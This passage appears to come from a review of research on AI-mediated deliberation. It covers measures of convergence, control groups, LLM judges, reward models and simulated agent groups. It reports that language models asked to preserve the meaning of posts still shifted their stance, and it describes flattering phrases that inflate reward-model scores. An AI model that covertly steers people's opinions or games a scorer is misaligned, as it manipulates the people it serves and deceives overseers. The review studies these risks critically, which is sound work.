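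Yang and Bachmann define their "polarisation index", a measure of spread, in two ways. In the text, it is the standard deviation divided by the length of the scale, but in a chart caption it is the standard deviation after the discussion divided by the standard deviation before it. On this scale the first version can hardly exceed 0.5, so the published values of 0.75 and 0.95 must come from the second. These values mean that the spread fell by 25% and 5%.

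The 25% fall was on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. On this statement, 53.1% of voters changed their answer, and the average moved slightly towards disagreement, from −0.03 to −0.34. The 5% fall was on leaving AI's effects on industry to the market, where only 30.0% changed their answer.

A third statement, that governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes, shows why a change in the average should be treated separately from a change in spread. The average moved from −0.17 to 0.69, a large shift on a 5-point scale. Yang and Bachmann's "consensus index" for this statement, defined in the caption as 1/(1 + standard deviation), rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, which means the spread fell by about 8%. Participants' opinions mostly shifted in the same direction and moved only slightly closer to each other.

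These figures suggest that the measures work outside a laboratory, but they are weak evidence about the effects of deliberation. There was no comparison group, and participants could see the votes on a screen, so some may have gone along with the majority. Yang and Bachmann suggest secret voting for this reason. Some participants also questioned the wording of the statements, and a person who reads a statement differently the second time may change their answer without changing their view.

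### Ceilings and missing members

In the main Habermas Machine cohorts, about 23% of rounds began without any disagreement, so their index could not rise. If the index did not change in those rounds, the average rise of 8 points implies a rise of about 10 points in the rest. Including more groups that already agree makes the same mediator look less effective, which is another reason to report divisive rounds separately.

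The ends of the scale can also make opinions appear to converge when they haven't. Suppose five people rate a claim 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and an argument then makes each of them two points more favourable. Ratings can't go above 7, so the new ones are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7. The variance falls from 1.7 to 0.2, even though their underlying opinions may differ as much as before.

People who leave can have an even larger effect. Suppose a group's ratings are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and the only opponent leaves before the second rating. Even if nobody changes their mind, the group agreement index rises from 60 to 100 and the variance falls from 5 to 0.

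Tessler and colleagues avoid this error by charting only rounds in which all five members gave both ratings. But this means that when a member who disagrees leaves, the whole group is missing from the charts. If unhappy members are more likely to leave, the remaining groups will be the more harmonious ones.

Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,253 reached the stage at which groups formed. The final sample was the 1,173 people in groups where everyone finished. Losses were similar in all three conditions, so they are less likely to have biased the comparison between conditions. However, the people who left might have converged differently from those who stayed.

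The Taipei workshop probably had gaps too. With at most 44 voters, the only way to get 53.1% is 17 people out of 32, so that figure leaves out at least a quarter of those attending. The 30.0% for another statement can't come from 32 voters, so the two percentages describe different sets of people. Publishing the number of voters behind each percentage would spare readers these calculations.

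## What caused the convergence

At least seven things can bring a group's ratings closer together, and several can happen at once, so a narrower spread of opinions after deliberation doesn't show that the deliberation caused it.

| Explanation | How it brings ratings together | A comparison that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reasons | Members hear arguments that change their minds | Groups that see one another's ratings but no reasons |
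| Conformity | Members go along with the group to fit in | Private ratings, repeated weeks later |
| Pull towards the majority | Dissenters treat the size of the larger side as evidence that it is right | Groups that learn only how many people are on each side |
| Steering by the mediator | Everyone moves towards the position that the text favours | Several mediators with different leanings |
| Wish to please the experimenter | Members guess that the researchers hope for agreement | Instructions that hint at a different hope |
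| Regression to the mean | Chance exaggerates the first disagreement and then fades | Controls whom the researchers select by the same rule |
| Being asked twice | People give a more considered or more moderate second answer | Controls who answer both surveys and do nothing else |

### Chance and repeated questions

Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours all have the same lukewarm view of closing Market Street. Each person answers 3 or 5 on the 7-point scale, more or less by tossing a coin. In about 50 pairs, one neighbour says 3 and the other says 5. A researcher who wants to study disagreement keeps those 50 pairs and asks them again a week later. Nobody has talked to anybody about it or changed their mind, but each person again picks 3 or 5 by chance, so only about 25 pairs still disagree and the average gap has dropped from 2 points to 1.

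This is regression to the mean. If the researcher had kept all 100 pairs, about 50 would have disagreed both times and the average gap would have stayed at 1. Chance errors therefore shrink the spread only when researchers select people or groups because they were far apart or extreme. Analysing divisive rounds separately is good practice for other reasons, but it selects groups in this way, so it needs a control group selected the same way.

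*Just the Facts*, a 2026 experiment in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, includes a check for regression to the mean. It selected people who believed their chosen theory at or above the midpoint of the scale, so some of their ratings should have fallen by chance. Ratings fell by only 1.40 points among controls who met the same entry condition but talked to the AI about something else, while dozens of people in the study moved by more than 25 points. Regression to the mean evidently explains little of the change.

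Li and colleagues also selected for disagreement. Where they could, they used the first ratings to put at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in each group of three. But they measured the narrowing from the second rating, which could reduce the effect of chance errors in the first. This helps less than it might, because only 17.4% of the people who watched the unrelated video changed their answer between those two ratings. Many may simply have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, along with any errors.

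Surveying people twice on the same question can also shrink the spread of their opinions, even if researchers didn't select the sample for disagreement. The first survey may prompt people to think about a question they had never considered. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning.

### Two deliberative polls with control groups

The best evidence on repeated asking comes from *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions a panel of experts and answers the survey again. Both polls were collaborations with Meta, which owns Facebook. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in virtual reality spaces, with 6,342 deliberators from 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI, with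 1,529 deliberators from four countries.

Participants joined up to four online sessions, typically in rooms of five to 12 people. Software managed the queue of speakers and gave each up to 45 seconds. The organisers randomly assigned 6,101 people in 2022 and 1,094 in 2023 to control groups, who answered both surveys but received no materials and joined no discussions. Everyone rated 71 questions in 2022 and 44 in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 10.

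| Median across questions | Deliberators, 2022 | Controls, 2022 | Deliberators, 2023 | Controls, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Stance softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

In the 2022 poll, the deliberators' variance fell by 4.0%, but the controls converged more. Question by question, the deliberators' change in variance was typically 4.0 percentage points higher than the controls' (p = 0.037). In 2023 it was 1.7 points lower (p = 0.014). Compared with repeated asking alone, deliberation therefore left opinions slightly more spread out in 2022 and slightly less spread out in 2023.

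The results also varied by question, which these medians don't show. In 2022, variance rose on only 3% of questions among the controls, and never by as much as 1%, but it rose on 39% among the deliberators. In 2023, it rose on 2% of questions among the controls and 9% among the deliberators. Repeated asking narrowed opinion slightly on nearly every question, while deliberation brought people together on some issues and drove them apart on others. An experiment that tests only three or four questions could easily find either convergence or divergence.

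### Changing places

Two groups can converge by the same amount in very different ways. In this example, four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves inwards | After, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The final ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7 in both cases, so the variance falls from 13.3 to 3.3 either way. But if everyone moves inwards, Ana is still the least favourable and Dev the most. If they change places, Ben overtakes everyone and Cara drops to the bottom. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing, and they measure it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

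$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four people make six pairs. If everyone moves inwards without changing places, all six pairs keep their order and tau is 1. If people change places so that three pairs keep their order and three reverse, tau is 0. If all six reverse, tau is −1. A lower tau means that more pairs have reversed. Shifting everyone's rating by the same amount leaves tau at 1, because tau depends only on the order of the ratings. It can therefore reveal changes in order that the mean and variance miss.

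Many people give identical ratings on an 11-point scale, so the researchers break ties by adding a small random number to each person's answers. Each person's number stays the same before and after, so two people who answer 5 both times don't count as having swapped places.

The deliberators had a lower tau than the controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, a far more consistent result than the one for variance. A tau of 0.296 means that 64.8% of pairs kept their order, and 0.248 means that 62.4% did. The effect was small in each poll, with deliberation reversing an extra two or three pairs in every hundred.

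### Did people reconsider?

Goyal and colleagues think the mixing suggests genuine reconsideration, because conformity or regression to the mean would move everyone towards the middle without changing their order. This argument has two problems.

Random answers also lower tau. If everyone answered the second survey at random, tau would be close to zero and the data would appear to show enormous mixing. The researchers therefore use the controls to estimate the ordinary amount of noise. This works only if deliberators answer as carefully as controls, but deliberators have just sat through several sessions and may be tired.

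By a rough calculation, about 15% of deliberators would have had to answer the second survey at random for carelessness to explain the whole difference in either year, assuming they otherwise behaved like controls. That seems like a lot, especially for people who had just spent hours on the subject. A little extra noise in everybody's answers would be harder to rule out. A third survey a few weeks later would help, because people who had really reconsidered should give third answers closer to their second than to their first.

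The result for stance softening doesn't settle the matter either. This measure is the correlation between people's first answer and their subsequent change, with the sign reversed, so it is high when people at the extremes move inwards. If the spread stays the same and *r* is the correlation between first and second answers, then

$$\text{softening}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

Goyal and colleagues point out that completely random answers (*r* = 0) give a softening score of 0.71. The 2022 controls scored 0.582, which implies a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between the first and second answers of people who had done nothing in between. Anything that weakens this correlation raises softening and usually lowers tau. The deliberators' slightly higher softening scores therefore add little independent support for the finding about mixing.

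The other problem is that these figures cover all participants together rather than each room separately. Conformity within rooms can change how people rank in the whole population. Suppose someone at 4 joins an enthusiastic room and moves up to 7 to fit in, while someone at 6 joins a sceptical room and moves down to 3. Their order has reversed, even though neither weighed an argument.

Population variance can mislead in a similar way. If two people in each of two rooms start at 2 and 8, and both end at 2 in one room and at 8 in the other, each room has converged completely but the variance across all four people is unchanged. The controls' results are a strong reason to distrust any before-and-after comparison without a control group, but we can't infer from them how much narrowing to expect in a group of five.

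### Reasons or numbers?

To study what changes people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues used a third event, Shaping Our Future, a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. It had no control group, but the researchers could match its transcripts to each room's surveys. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified their point and how new their content was.

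Opinion in a room moved towards the side that its members argued for. Statements were scored from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support), and a room whose statements averaged half a point higher moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 11-point scale. People who said nothing about a proposal also moved with the room, though less, so speakers persuading themselves can't fully explain the shift.

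Hearing many people support a proposal could change minds through reasons or social pressure. Justification scores help separate the two, because social pressure should work about as well without reasons. When justification was one point higher on a 5-point scale, the effect of a one-point rise in support grew from about 1.6 to 2.1 points (p = 0.021). Novelty made no detectable difference.

This is some of the better evidence that reasons matter, but it is still a correlation. People may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then argued for their new position, though this is less of a concern for those who didn't speak. "Justification" also meant that a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving personal story would have scored well. An experiment could provide stronger evidence by having trained speakers defend the same position with good reasons in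 some groups and poor reasons in others.

### Reading opinions without a mediator

Tessler and colleagues tested several rival explanations for the roughly 8-point rise in the group agreement index in the Habermas Machine experiments. Their most important check used an opinion-exposure cohort of 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions instead of a mediator's statements.

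The index for the unmediated groups changed by −0.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.6 to 1.6. Tessler and colleagues compared these groups with the mediated ones and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Being asked twice, regression to the mean and reading other people's views should have affected both sets of groups, so none of these is likely to explain the rise in the mediated groups.

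The check does not rule out several explanations. Participants who see a text called a "group statement" can guess that the researchers hope for agreement, and may answer accordingly. They may also conform to a position because it is presented as the group's, regardless of the reasons given for it. Or the extra work of writing critiques and reading revised statements may have changed the mediated groups' opinions. Giving people statements written for other groups would help here too, because if opinions converged just as much, the cause could not be the mediator's skill in combining these particular people's views.

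The result also does not mean that a mediator is necessary. In Li and colleagues' experiment, opinions converged after an unmediated text discussion. Live conversation may persuade people in a way that reading five paragraphs does not. The studies also used different measures, and the opinion-exposure groups could have moved closer together without changing their score on the agreement index.

An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won, so the effect may not depend on AI. But agreement may have been easiest to reach in those rounds.

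People who endorsed a statement more strongly were also more influenced by the other members, so Tessler and colleagues think that a good statement allowed people to shift their views. But some people may be more accommodating, and both endorse statements and adopt other people's views more readily.

### The pull of the majority

Initial majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for minorities. This is further evidence that the convergence was not due to chance, since random switching would tend to make minorities grow more often. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If each had a 10% chance of switching sides, the majority would lose an average of 0.4 members and gain 0.1.

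The ratings show the same pattern as the counts. The researchers recoded the 7-point scale so that higher numbers meant more support for the majority's position, and on this scale the average rose by 0.52 points in the first cohort. Something moved people towards the majority's position overall, although the minority also gained support fairly often.

Opinion may move towards the majority because the majority has better reasons, because it has more people to think of reasons, or because its size alone is persuasive. Participants never saw a vote count, but they could often guess the majority view from the statements. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested whether people moved because they had read many statements that leaned towards the majority. They placed the statements on the embedding line between "agree" and "disagree" and calculated the fraction that fell on the majority's side of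 the group's median opinion. This fraction did not predict movement towards the majority (p = 0.37).

The result makes simple repetition a less likely cause, but it doesn't show that people responded to reasons. One fair-minded statement that mentions "most of us" could reveal the majority view as clearly as four slanted ones.

### Did the mediator steer?

An AI mediator could also produce agreement by nudging everyone towards its own view. Tessler and colleagues tested this in the citizens' assembly, which used a representative sample of 200 people. They calculated how often the machine's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. Groups that received more of these statements did not move significantly more towards agreeing (p = 0.152).

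This result does not rule out that the mediator's statements steered people's opinions. The estimate is that a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" would have 11 percentage points more members moving that way than a group with no such statements. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 26 points, so it includes both no effect and a large one. Errors in judging where the statements fall between "agree" and "disagree" would also tend to hide a real relationship. And because the test measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, it could miss a mediator steering people by choosing which of their reasons to repeat.

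In the main cohorts, 96% of group statements fell within the range of the members' own positions on this line, which limits how far the machine could steer the group. But when a group's opinions run from strong support to strong opposition, a mediator can favour one side heavily and still stay within the range.

Evidence from other systems is a reason to keep checking for steering. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the stance of the posts on most topics. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the researchers work, different models tended to shift posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. Replacing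 one company's model with another's may therefore be a weak test for steering.

A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict the bias it introduces either. The correlation between the two was only 0.41. On atheism, the models tended to express favourable views but edit posts in the opposite direction.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people repeatedly read one another's views through such a system. In the simplest version, an opinion *x* between 0 and 1 reaches other people as

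$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

where ν (nu) is the position that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* is how much of the original opinion survives. Suppose *m* is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. An opinion of 0.5 then comes across as 0.53, which hardly anyone would notice. But if people give 20% of the weight to their own starting opinion and 80% to what they hear from everyone else, an average of 0.5 eventually settles at about 0.59. The bias has nearly tripled, because people pass on opinions that the AI has already shifted and it then shifts them again.

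A single session with the Habermas Machine has too few rounds on each question for much of this to happen. It would be a bigger concern for a council that used the same mediator every month. The mediator's instructions would need testing as well as the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses the Grok chatbot to explain posts. They found a bias in favour of pro-life posts and traced it to one line of the prompt, an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

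People's opinions can shift after talking to an AI even when it isn't supposed to argue for anything. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held a spoken conversation with an AI and rated an issue from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). After a non-directive conversation, they moved 0.54 points towards "not far enough", compared with 0.22 points in the control group. Their opinions did not converge; the standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.88. The shift could reflect a bias in the AI or the effect of talking the issue through.

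Li and colleagues concluded that their chatbot did not systematically push people, because total opinion change was about the same with and without it. The direction of change is better evidence of whether it pushed them, and that didn't differ between the conditions either. On average, participants became about a third of a point less favourable to facial recognition and to Medicaid work requirements, whether or not they had talked to the chatbot.

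### The same shift in many groups

Every group in the citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions, though it was marginal for the last three in this table:

| Claim | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
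| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

If separate groups keep reaching the same position, pressure to fit in with four particular people is a poor explanation, because it should push different groups in different directions. Tessler and colleagues connect the result to Habermas's idea that free debate leads people towards a common position. The same arguments may have come up in every group and persuaded people each time.

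But all the groups also had the same mediator, lived through the same weeks of news and answered identically worded questions. All five shifts were towards agreeing with the claim as the researchers had worded it. This may be a coincidence, or spending an hour looking for agreement may have made participants more likely to agree with any claim. The researchers could test for this by reversing half of the claims. Li and colleagues' results show that separate groups can shift in the same direction without a mediator, so a shared shift isn't in itself evidence that the mediator steered them.

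### Eighty earlier studies

Researchers debated whether discussion brings people together long before language models could write statements. They worried most about homogenisation and group polarisation. Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of opinion within a group, whatever its cause. Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another.

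In deliberative polls, opinions within small groups have generally converged only slightly on average, and groups have moved towards the middle a little more often than towards an extreme. The polls' design probably helps explain this, because organisers mix people at random and don't ask them to reach a joint decision. People in a consensus experiment have a stronger reason to converge, because their task is to find agreement.

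The wider evidence is mixed. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022, of which 29 found that discussion increased polarisation and 31 found that it reduced it. The results differ partly because the studies define polarisation differently. Some count a group as more polarised when everyone gathers near one extreme, even though its members are now closer together, so not all of the 29 studies found that opinions moved further apart.

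The make-up of the group seems to matter. Polarisation increased in seven of the 11 studies of like-minded groups, compared with 26% of the studies of mixed groups. Facilitation matters too, or appears to:

| | Studies finding more polarisation | Studies finding less |
|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 56% | 16% |

A facilitator may keep the discussion civil and make sure that people hear both sides. But Caluwaerts and colleagues suggest that participants may also infer from the facilitator's presence what the researchers expect. An AI mediator that says it is looking for common ground could have the same effect.

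The results also vary by field. Nearly 60% of the political science studies found that discussion reduced polarisation, while nearly 60% of the social psychology studies found that discussion increased it. Both fields could be right about the discussions they studied, since political scientists tend to use longer, more structured ones. But journals may also prefer results that fit their field's expectations. The review can't determine the cause because few of the studies tested competing explanations.

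### Do the changes last?

A delayed survey is one way to separate a change of mind from a polite answer, but researchers rarely use one. Caluwaerts and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 studies reported effects measured immediately after the discussion. Participants in the Habermas Machine research also gave their second ratings at the end of the session.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report one of the most thorough follow-ups in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They studied America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and surveyed the participants and 844 controls several times over the following year. They focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats at the start. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of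 them. The controls' views hardly changed over the same period, which suggests that regression to the mean, a risk when choosing the most divisive proposals, doesn't fully explain the convergence.

Ten months later, the participants had largely returned to their original views. Some differences remained, but the long-term effect disappeared when the researchers compared participants with controls. Fishkin and colleagues see no problem with this when the purpose is to consult the public, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. It matters more to anyone who hopes that deliberation will leave a society less divided.

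The original change may have been sincere even though it faded. The participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, and people forget even good arguments. Not every effect faded. Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which a survey of policy opinions alone would have missed.

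## Automated judges and simulated participants

Asking people for ratings takes time and money. Bakker and colleagues report that their 2022 study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, cost about £46,000. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected almost 130,000 scores from language models for about $237. A program can also score hundreds of drafts while a group waits, too many for the group to rate itself. Researchers therefore often use one of four substitutes for people's answers.

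| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | A participant's opinion and the group statement | A number from −1 to 1 | That participant's endorsement rating |
| Reward model | The question, one participant's opinion and a statement | A score for how much that participant would like the statement | Endorsement ratings and rankings |
| LLM judge | Instructions, a statement and sometimes an opinion | A score, or a choice between two statements | Ratings by participants or outside raters |
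| Group of AI agents | A profile or a first answer for each simulated person | A discussion and a set of final opinions | The participants, including their before-and-after ratings |

### Text similarity

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

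The main weakness of cosine similarity is that contradictory statements can score as similar. Suppose each sentence is represented only by its word counts. "The council should close Market Street" has six words, and "The council should not close Market Street" has the same six plus "not", so their cosine is 6 ÷ √(6 × 7), or 0.93. Modern embeddings handle negation better than word counts do, but opposing opinions still tend to get similar embeddings because they are about the same topic.

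*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) used cosine similarity as its main measure. Thirty Greek students held 75 discussions in pairs, on questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in healthcare. A language model proposed a compromise and revised it if either student objected. The average similarity between each student's first opinion and the proposal the pair accepted was 0.70 for ChatGPT 4.0, 0.61 for AI21 Jamba and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2, all models from 2023 or 2024.

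Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles concluded that ChatGPT was the best facilitator. But the students had accepted all these proposals, so the scores measure how far each accepted text was from the students' starting points, not how much they agreed with it. A proposal that persuaded someone of a new idea would score badly. They acknowledge that the measure may miss qualitative aspects of agreement.

Their data may even contain a counterexample. Two students took part in each of 75 discussions, so there should be 150 scores, but the paper reports 124: 50 for ChatGPT, 40 for Mistral and 34 for Jamba. If the missing scores come from discussions that ended without an accepted proposal, Mistral's proposals were accepted more often than Jamba's even though they were less similar to the students' opinions.

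Similarity also rewards copying, since a statement that repeats one member's opinion word for word scores 1 with that member. Tessler and colleagues used the line between "agree" and "disagree", which removes much of the shared topic but still doesn't show whether anyone endorses a text.

### Agreement predicted by a reward model

A reward model is a closer substitute for a rating because it learns from ratings. Bakker and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, adjusting the model to score the statement that person preferred higher than the other.

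This method determines only the differences between scores. Adding 3 points to all of one participant's scores would not change the preferences the model predicts. The scores therefore show which of two statements a participant would prefer, but not whether they would agree with either.

It also causes trouble when a system combines scores from several people. Adding 3 points to all of one member's scores raises every draft's mean by the same amount, so the same draft still has the highest mean. But that member will rarely have the lowest score, so a system that tries to protect the least satisfied member may protect the wrong person. Unless the designers corrected for this, it may also help explain why choosing drafts by their predicted minimum worked no better than choosing by the mean in the 2022 experiment.

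### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a system writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. That draft is probably good, but the model probably overrated it, because overrated drafts are more likely to be chosen. The chosen draft's predicted rating is therefore too high on average, even if the model's errors average zero across all the drafts. This is the simplest form of over-optimisation, which means optimising a predicted score so strongly that it stops tracking the real one.

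In this example, the drafts' real average ratings vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation.

| Number of drafts | Winner's predicted rating | Winner's real rating | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 5.44 | 5.22 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 5.75 | 5.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.38 | 5.69 | 0.69 |

Selection still helps here, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a flattering phrase that makes the model predict a rating of 7 when people would give the draft a 4. The chance that at least one draft contains the phrase is about 8% with 16 drafts and over 99% with 1,000. With 1,000 drafts, the system will therefore nearly always choose a statement that people like less than an average draft.

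Having people rate the selected drafts avoids this inflation. Bakker and colleagues did this, so the inflation doesn't affect their finding that selection raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13%. They also trained the reward model in two rounds. The first version helped choose the drafts that people rated in the second round, and those ratings were used to train the final version. This is a sensible precaution because the final version can learn which drafts the first scored highly but people disliked.

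### LLM judges and DeliberationBank

An LLM judge needs only instructions, not training data from participants. For example, *Agora* includes a prompt for scoring a statement from 0 to 100 on clarity, coherence and three other qualities. But the choice of judge can decide the result, as in *Habermolt*, where the two judges gave opposite verdicts.

The largest test of such judges on public deliberation is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion of their own and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

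- representativeness (how well the summary captures the rater's own opinion)
- informativeness (how much varied detail it gives)
- neutrality (whether it avoids biased language)
- policy approval (whether it seems suitable for making decisions)

Each person also compared the summary with another one. The researchers gave the same opinions, summaries and instructions to LLM judges, which were general-purpose models without extra training. The correlation between the LLMs' judgments and people's never exceeded 0.4. Correlations for ratings were highest on representativeness and policy approval, at about 0.30 to 0.35. Those for comparisons were generally lower, though informativeness reached about 0.37. Larger models did better than very small ones, so models from late 2026 may well do better than these.

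The researchers also trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human responses and tested it on the other 900. Its overall correlation with people's judgements was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also hundreds of times faster. Even so, a correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in people's judgements.

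Some of the gain may come from how the researchers split the data. Six people judged each summary, and the researchers split the data randomly by response rather than by summary. Nearly every summary in the test set must therefore also appear in the training set, with other people's ratings. The trained judge could have learned which summaries people liked, an advantage it would not have in a new consultation.

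### Eighteen models and the minority gap

DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. The order within that narrow range is uncertain. When the researchers compared the judge's ranking of five models with people's ranking, the rank correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representativeness. With only five models, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.70 about 12% of the time.

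More importantly, summaries scored lower on representativeness among people who said they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The researchers asked 1,000 new people about each of two topics, and the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. The tariff gap could be as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The researchers also used embeddings to find people whose written opinions were unusual. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who considered themselves a minority, but summaries represented it less well too (by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI). Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

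However, all of these scores came from DeliberationJudge, not from minority members. People who considered themselves a minority often wrote hesitant answers, for instance that they were unsure what tariffs would do, and the judge may give such answers low scores whatever the summary contains. The finding is plausible and worrying, but it needs confirmation from people in the minority who have read the summaries.

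### When judges agree with one another

A statement's score isn't necessarily reliable just because several LLM judges agree on it. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three people scored legal analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than the people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each LLM judge's correlation with the people's average score was only 0.16 to 0.33.

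Disagreement among the human raters partly explains those low correlations. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one person's score, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three people's scores. LLM judges do much better where people agree. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), agreement between people was about 0.80 on a related index (Cohen's kappa), and 27 of 54 LLM judges reached human-level agreement. Consensus statements are probably closer to the legal case, since people who disagree about an issue will often disagree about a statement on it.

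In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether clearer instructions would help LLM judges. They split scoring rubrics into separate clauses and found the ones on which five LLM judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

On a standard set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from about 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the other clauses made almost no difference. But the judges' correlation with experts who had rated the same summaries did not clearly change (a change of −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

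To apply their explanation to Market Street, suppose a rubric asks whether a statement would make the street "safer". Some judges take this to mean fewer crashes and others less crime. If an editor changes the wording to "fewer crashes", the judges will agree more, but their scores will be no closer to those of neighbours who were worried about crime. Disagreement between judges can show which clause is unclear, but researchers still have to ask people what they meant by it.

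### Replaying human groups with AI agents

Shao tested replacing the whole experiment with groups of AI agents by replaying the 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people see four cards and a rule, and must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion, because language models otherwise solve the puzzle far more often than people do. In the main replay, the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash in either chat or reasoning mode.

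To compare the groups, Shao first had to determine how often the human groups had agreed. Suppose three of four members settle on the same cards, while the fourth says nothing and has a different, older answer on record. The group has full consensus if only active members count, but not if the silent member's answer counts too. Because so many participants were silent, this choice greatly affects the measured rate of agreement.

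| How to score the human groups | Groups | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forward every member's last recorded answer | 100 | 24% |
| Count only answers that members submitted | 98 | 52% |
| Count only members who posted a message | 100 | 57% |
| Count only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51% |

The agents almost never stayed silent, so comparing them with the 24% figure exaggerates the difference. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. The rate of full consensus was 51% for the people, 85% for the chat agents and 96% for the reasoning agents. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but counting only submitted answers gave almost the same gaps: 34 and 44 percentage points.

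Agreement among the agents was also a poor sign that they were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words so the agents could not recall the famous solution. The reasoning agents still reached full consensus in 99% of groups, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

In another test on the original puzzle, Shao prevented the agents from seeing one another's messages. Full consensus among the chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so their agreement depended heavily on communication. Among the reasoning agents, it fell only from 100% to 91%. These copies of the same model had mostly reached the same answer independently. An observer who saw only the final answers could have mistaken this for successful deliberation.

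### Agents discussing opinions

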